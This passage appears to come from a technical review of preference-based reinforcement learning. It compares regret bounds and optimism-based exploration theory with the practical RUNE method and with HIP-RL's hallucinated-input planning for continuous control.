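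The assumption of limited complexity is no more realistic. If a reward network can fit any combination of answers on 10,000 different pairs, earlier answers never determine the next one, so the network's Eluder dimension is at least 10,000. The bound of Chen and colleagues then allows the agent to do badly in each of the first 10,000 episodes. Networks often generalise much better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

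Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also assume a planner that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it receives, and suggest PPO or Soft Actor-Critic in practice. If a randomly drawn reward function puts all the reward on the key in Montezuma's Revenge, the planner has to find the key, which standard algorithms usually fail to do even with the game's true score. Random sampling gives the agent a reason to go somewhere new, but the proof assumes that the planner can find a way there.

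Part of the theory applies again if the features come from a frozen pretrained encoder and only a linear layer learns from the comparisons. The system can then compute $V_t$ and choose questions by D-optimal design. This is the Bayesian last layer described earlier, whose variance $\Delta f^{\top}\Sigma\,\Delta f$ is the square of the score above when $\Sigma=V_t^{-1}$. The theory still requires the reward to be close to a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. With 384 outputs, the $d^3$ in the bound for random sampling is about 57 million, compared with the 6,800 comparisons in the Atari experiments. The selection rule is therefore worth trying from pixels, but the guarantee is unlikely to be informative for a realistic number of comparisons.

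Zhan and colleagues make the assumptions about dynamics that come closest to the image setting. The features that describe the dynamics can be unknown, so their theory covers some problems where each image comes from one of a few hidden states. The reward features must still be known in advance.

### How far RUNE resembles the theory

RUNE's bonus and the ones in the proofs both encourage visits to places where rewards that fit the teacher's answers equally well differ. RUNE's standard deviation across three reward models roughly approximates Chen and colleagues' bonus, which is the largest difference between any two functions that fit. But three networks are a tiny sample of those functions, and the true reward is not guaranteed to lie within their spread.

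RUNE also measures uncertainty at each step, while the proofs use uncertainty about the difference between two whole trajectories. Suppose one reward model predicts 0.5 and then −0.5 for two consecutive steps, and another predicts −0.5 and then 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.5 at each step, so RUNE gives an exploration bonus for both. But each model's predictions sum to 0, so a comparison that includes both steps can't distinguish the models. The constant offsets described earlier cause the same problem. A planner that scores whole sequences, such as *UBP2*'s, could avoid both problems by subtracting each model's total for a reference sequence from its total for the candidate sequence, then measuring the spread of these differences across models.

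RUNE's weight on exploration falls exponentially with time, regardless of the teacher's answers. In the theory of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the weight $\beta_t$ instead grows slowly, and the uncertainty shrinks only in directions that comparisons have tested. In their cart experiments, $\beta_t$ rose from about 1 to 3.4 over 30 rounds. The scales of the two weights aren't comparable, but only the growing weight still rewards a discovery late in the run. No proof of this kind covers RUNE's schedule.

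### An attempt to bridge the gap

Zhang and Ramponi (2023) try to make optimism practical for continuous control in *HIP-RL*, short for "hallucinated inputs preference-based reinforcement learning". A learned model predicts the next state with a margin of uncertainty. The agent plans with an extra, imaginary control that can choose any outcome within that margin. If the model predicts that the gripper will be at 2.0, give or take 0.3, the planner may assume any position from 1.7 to 2.3.

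This turns optimism about the dynamics into an ordinary planning problem with more controls, without searching through every plausible model separately. Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes when Gaussian processes (statistical models that provide error margins) describe the dynamics and the reward.

The method suits state vectors, where each number has a physical meaning and a sensible error margin. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, the imaginary control would have to choose 7,056 values, and most combinations would not be possible images. Planning in the encoding of a learned world model would reduce that number, but the error margins would then depend on an encoder that may have left out what the teacher cares about.
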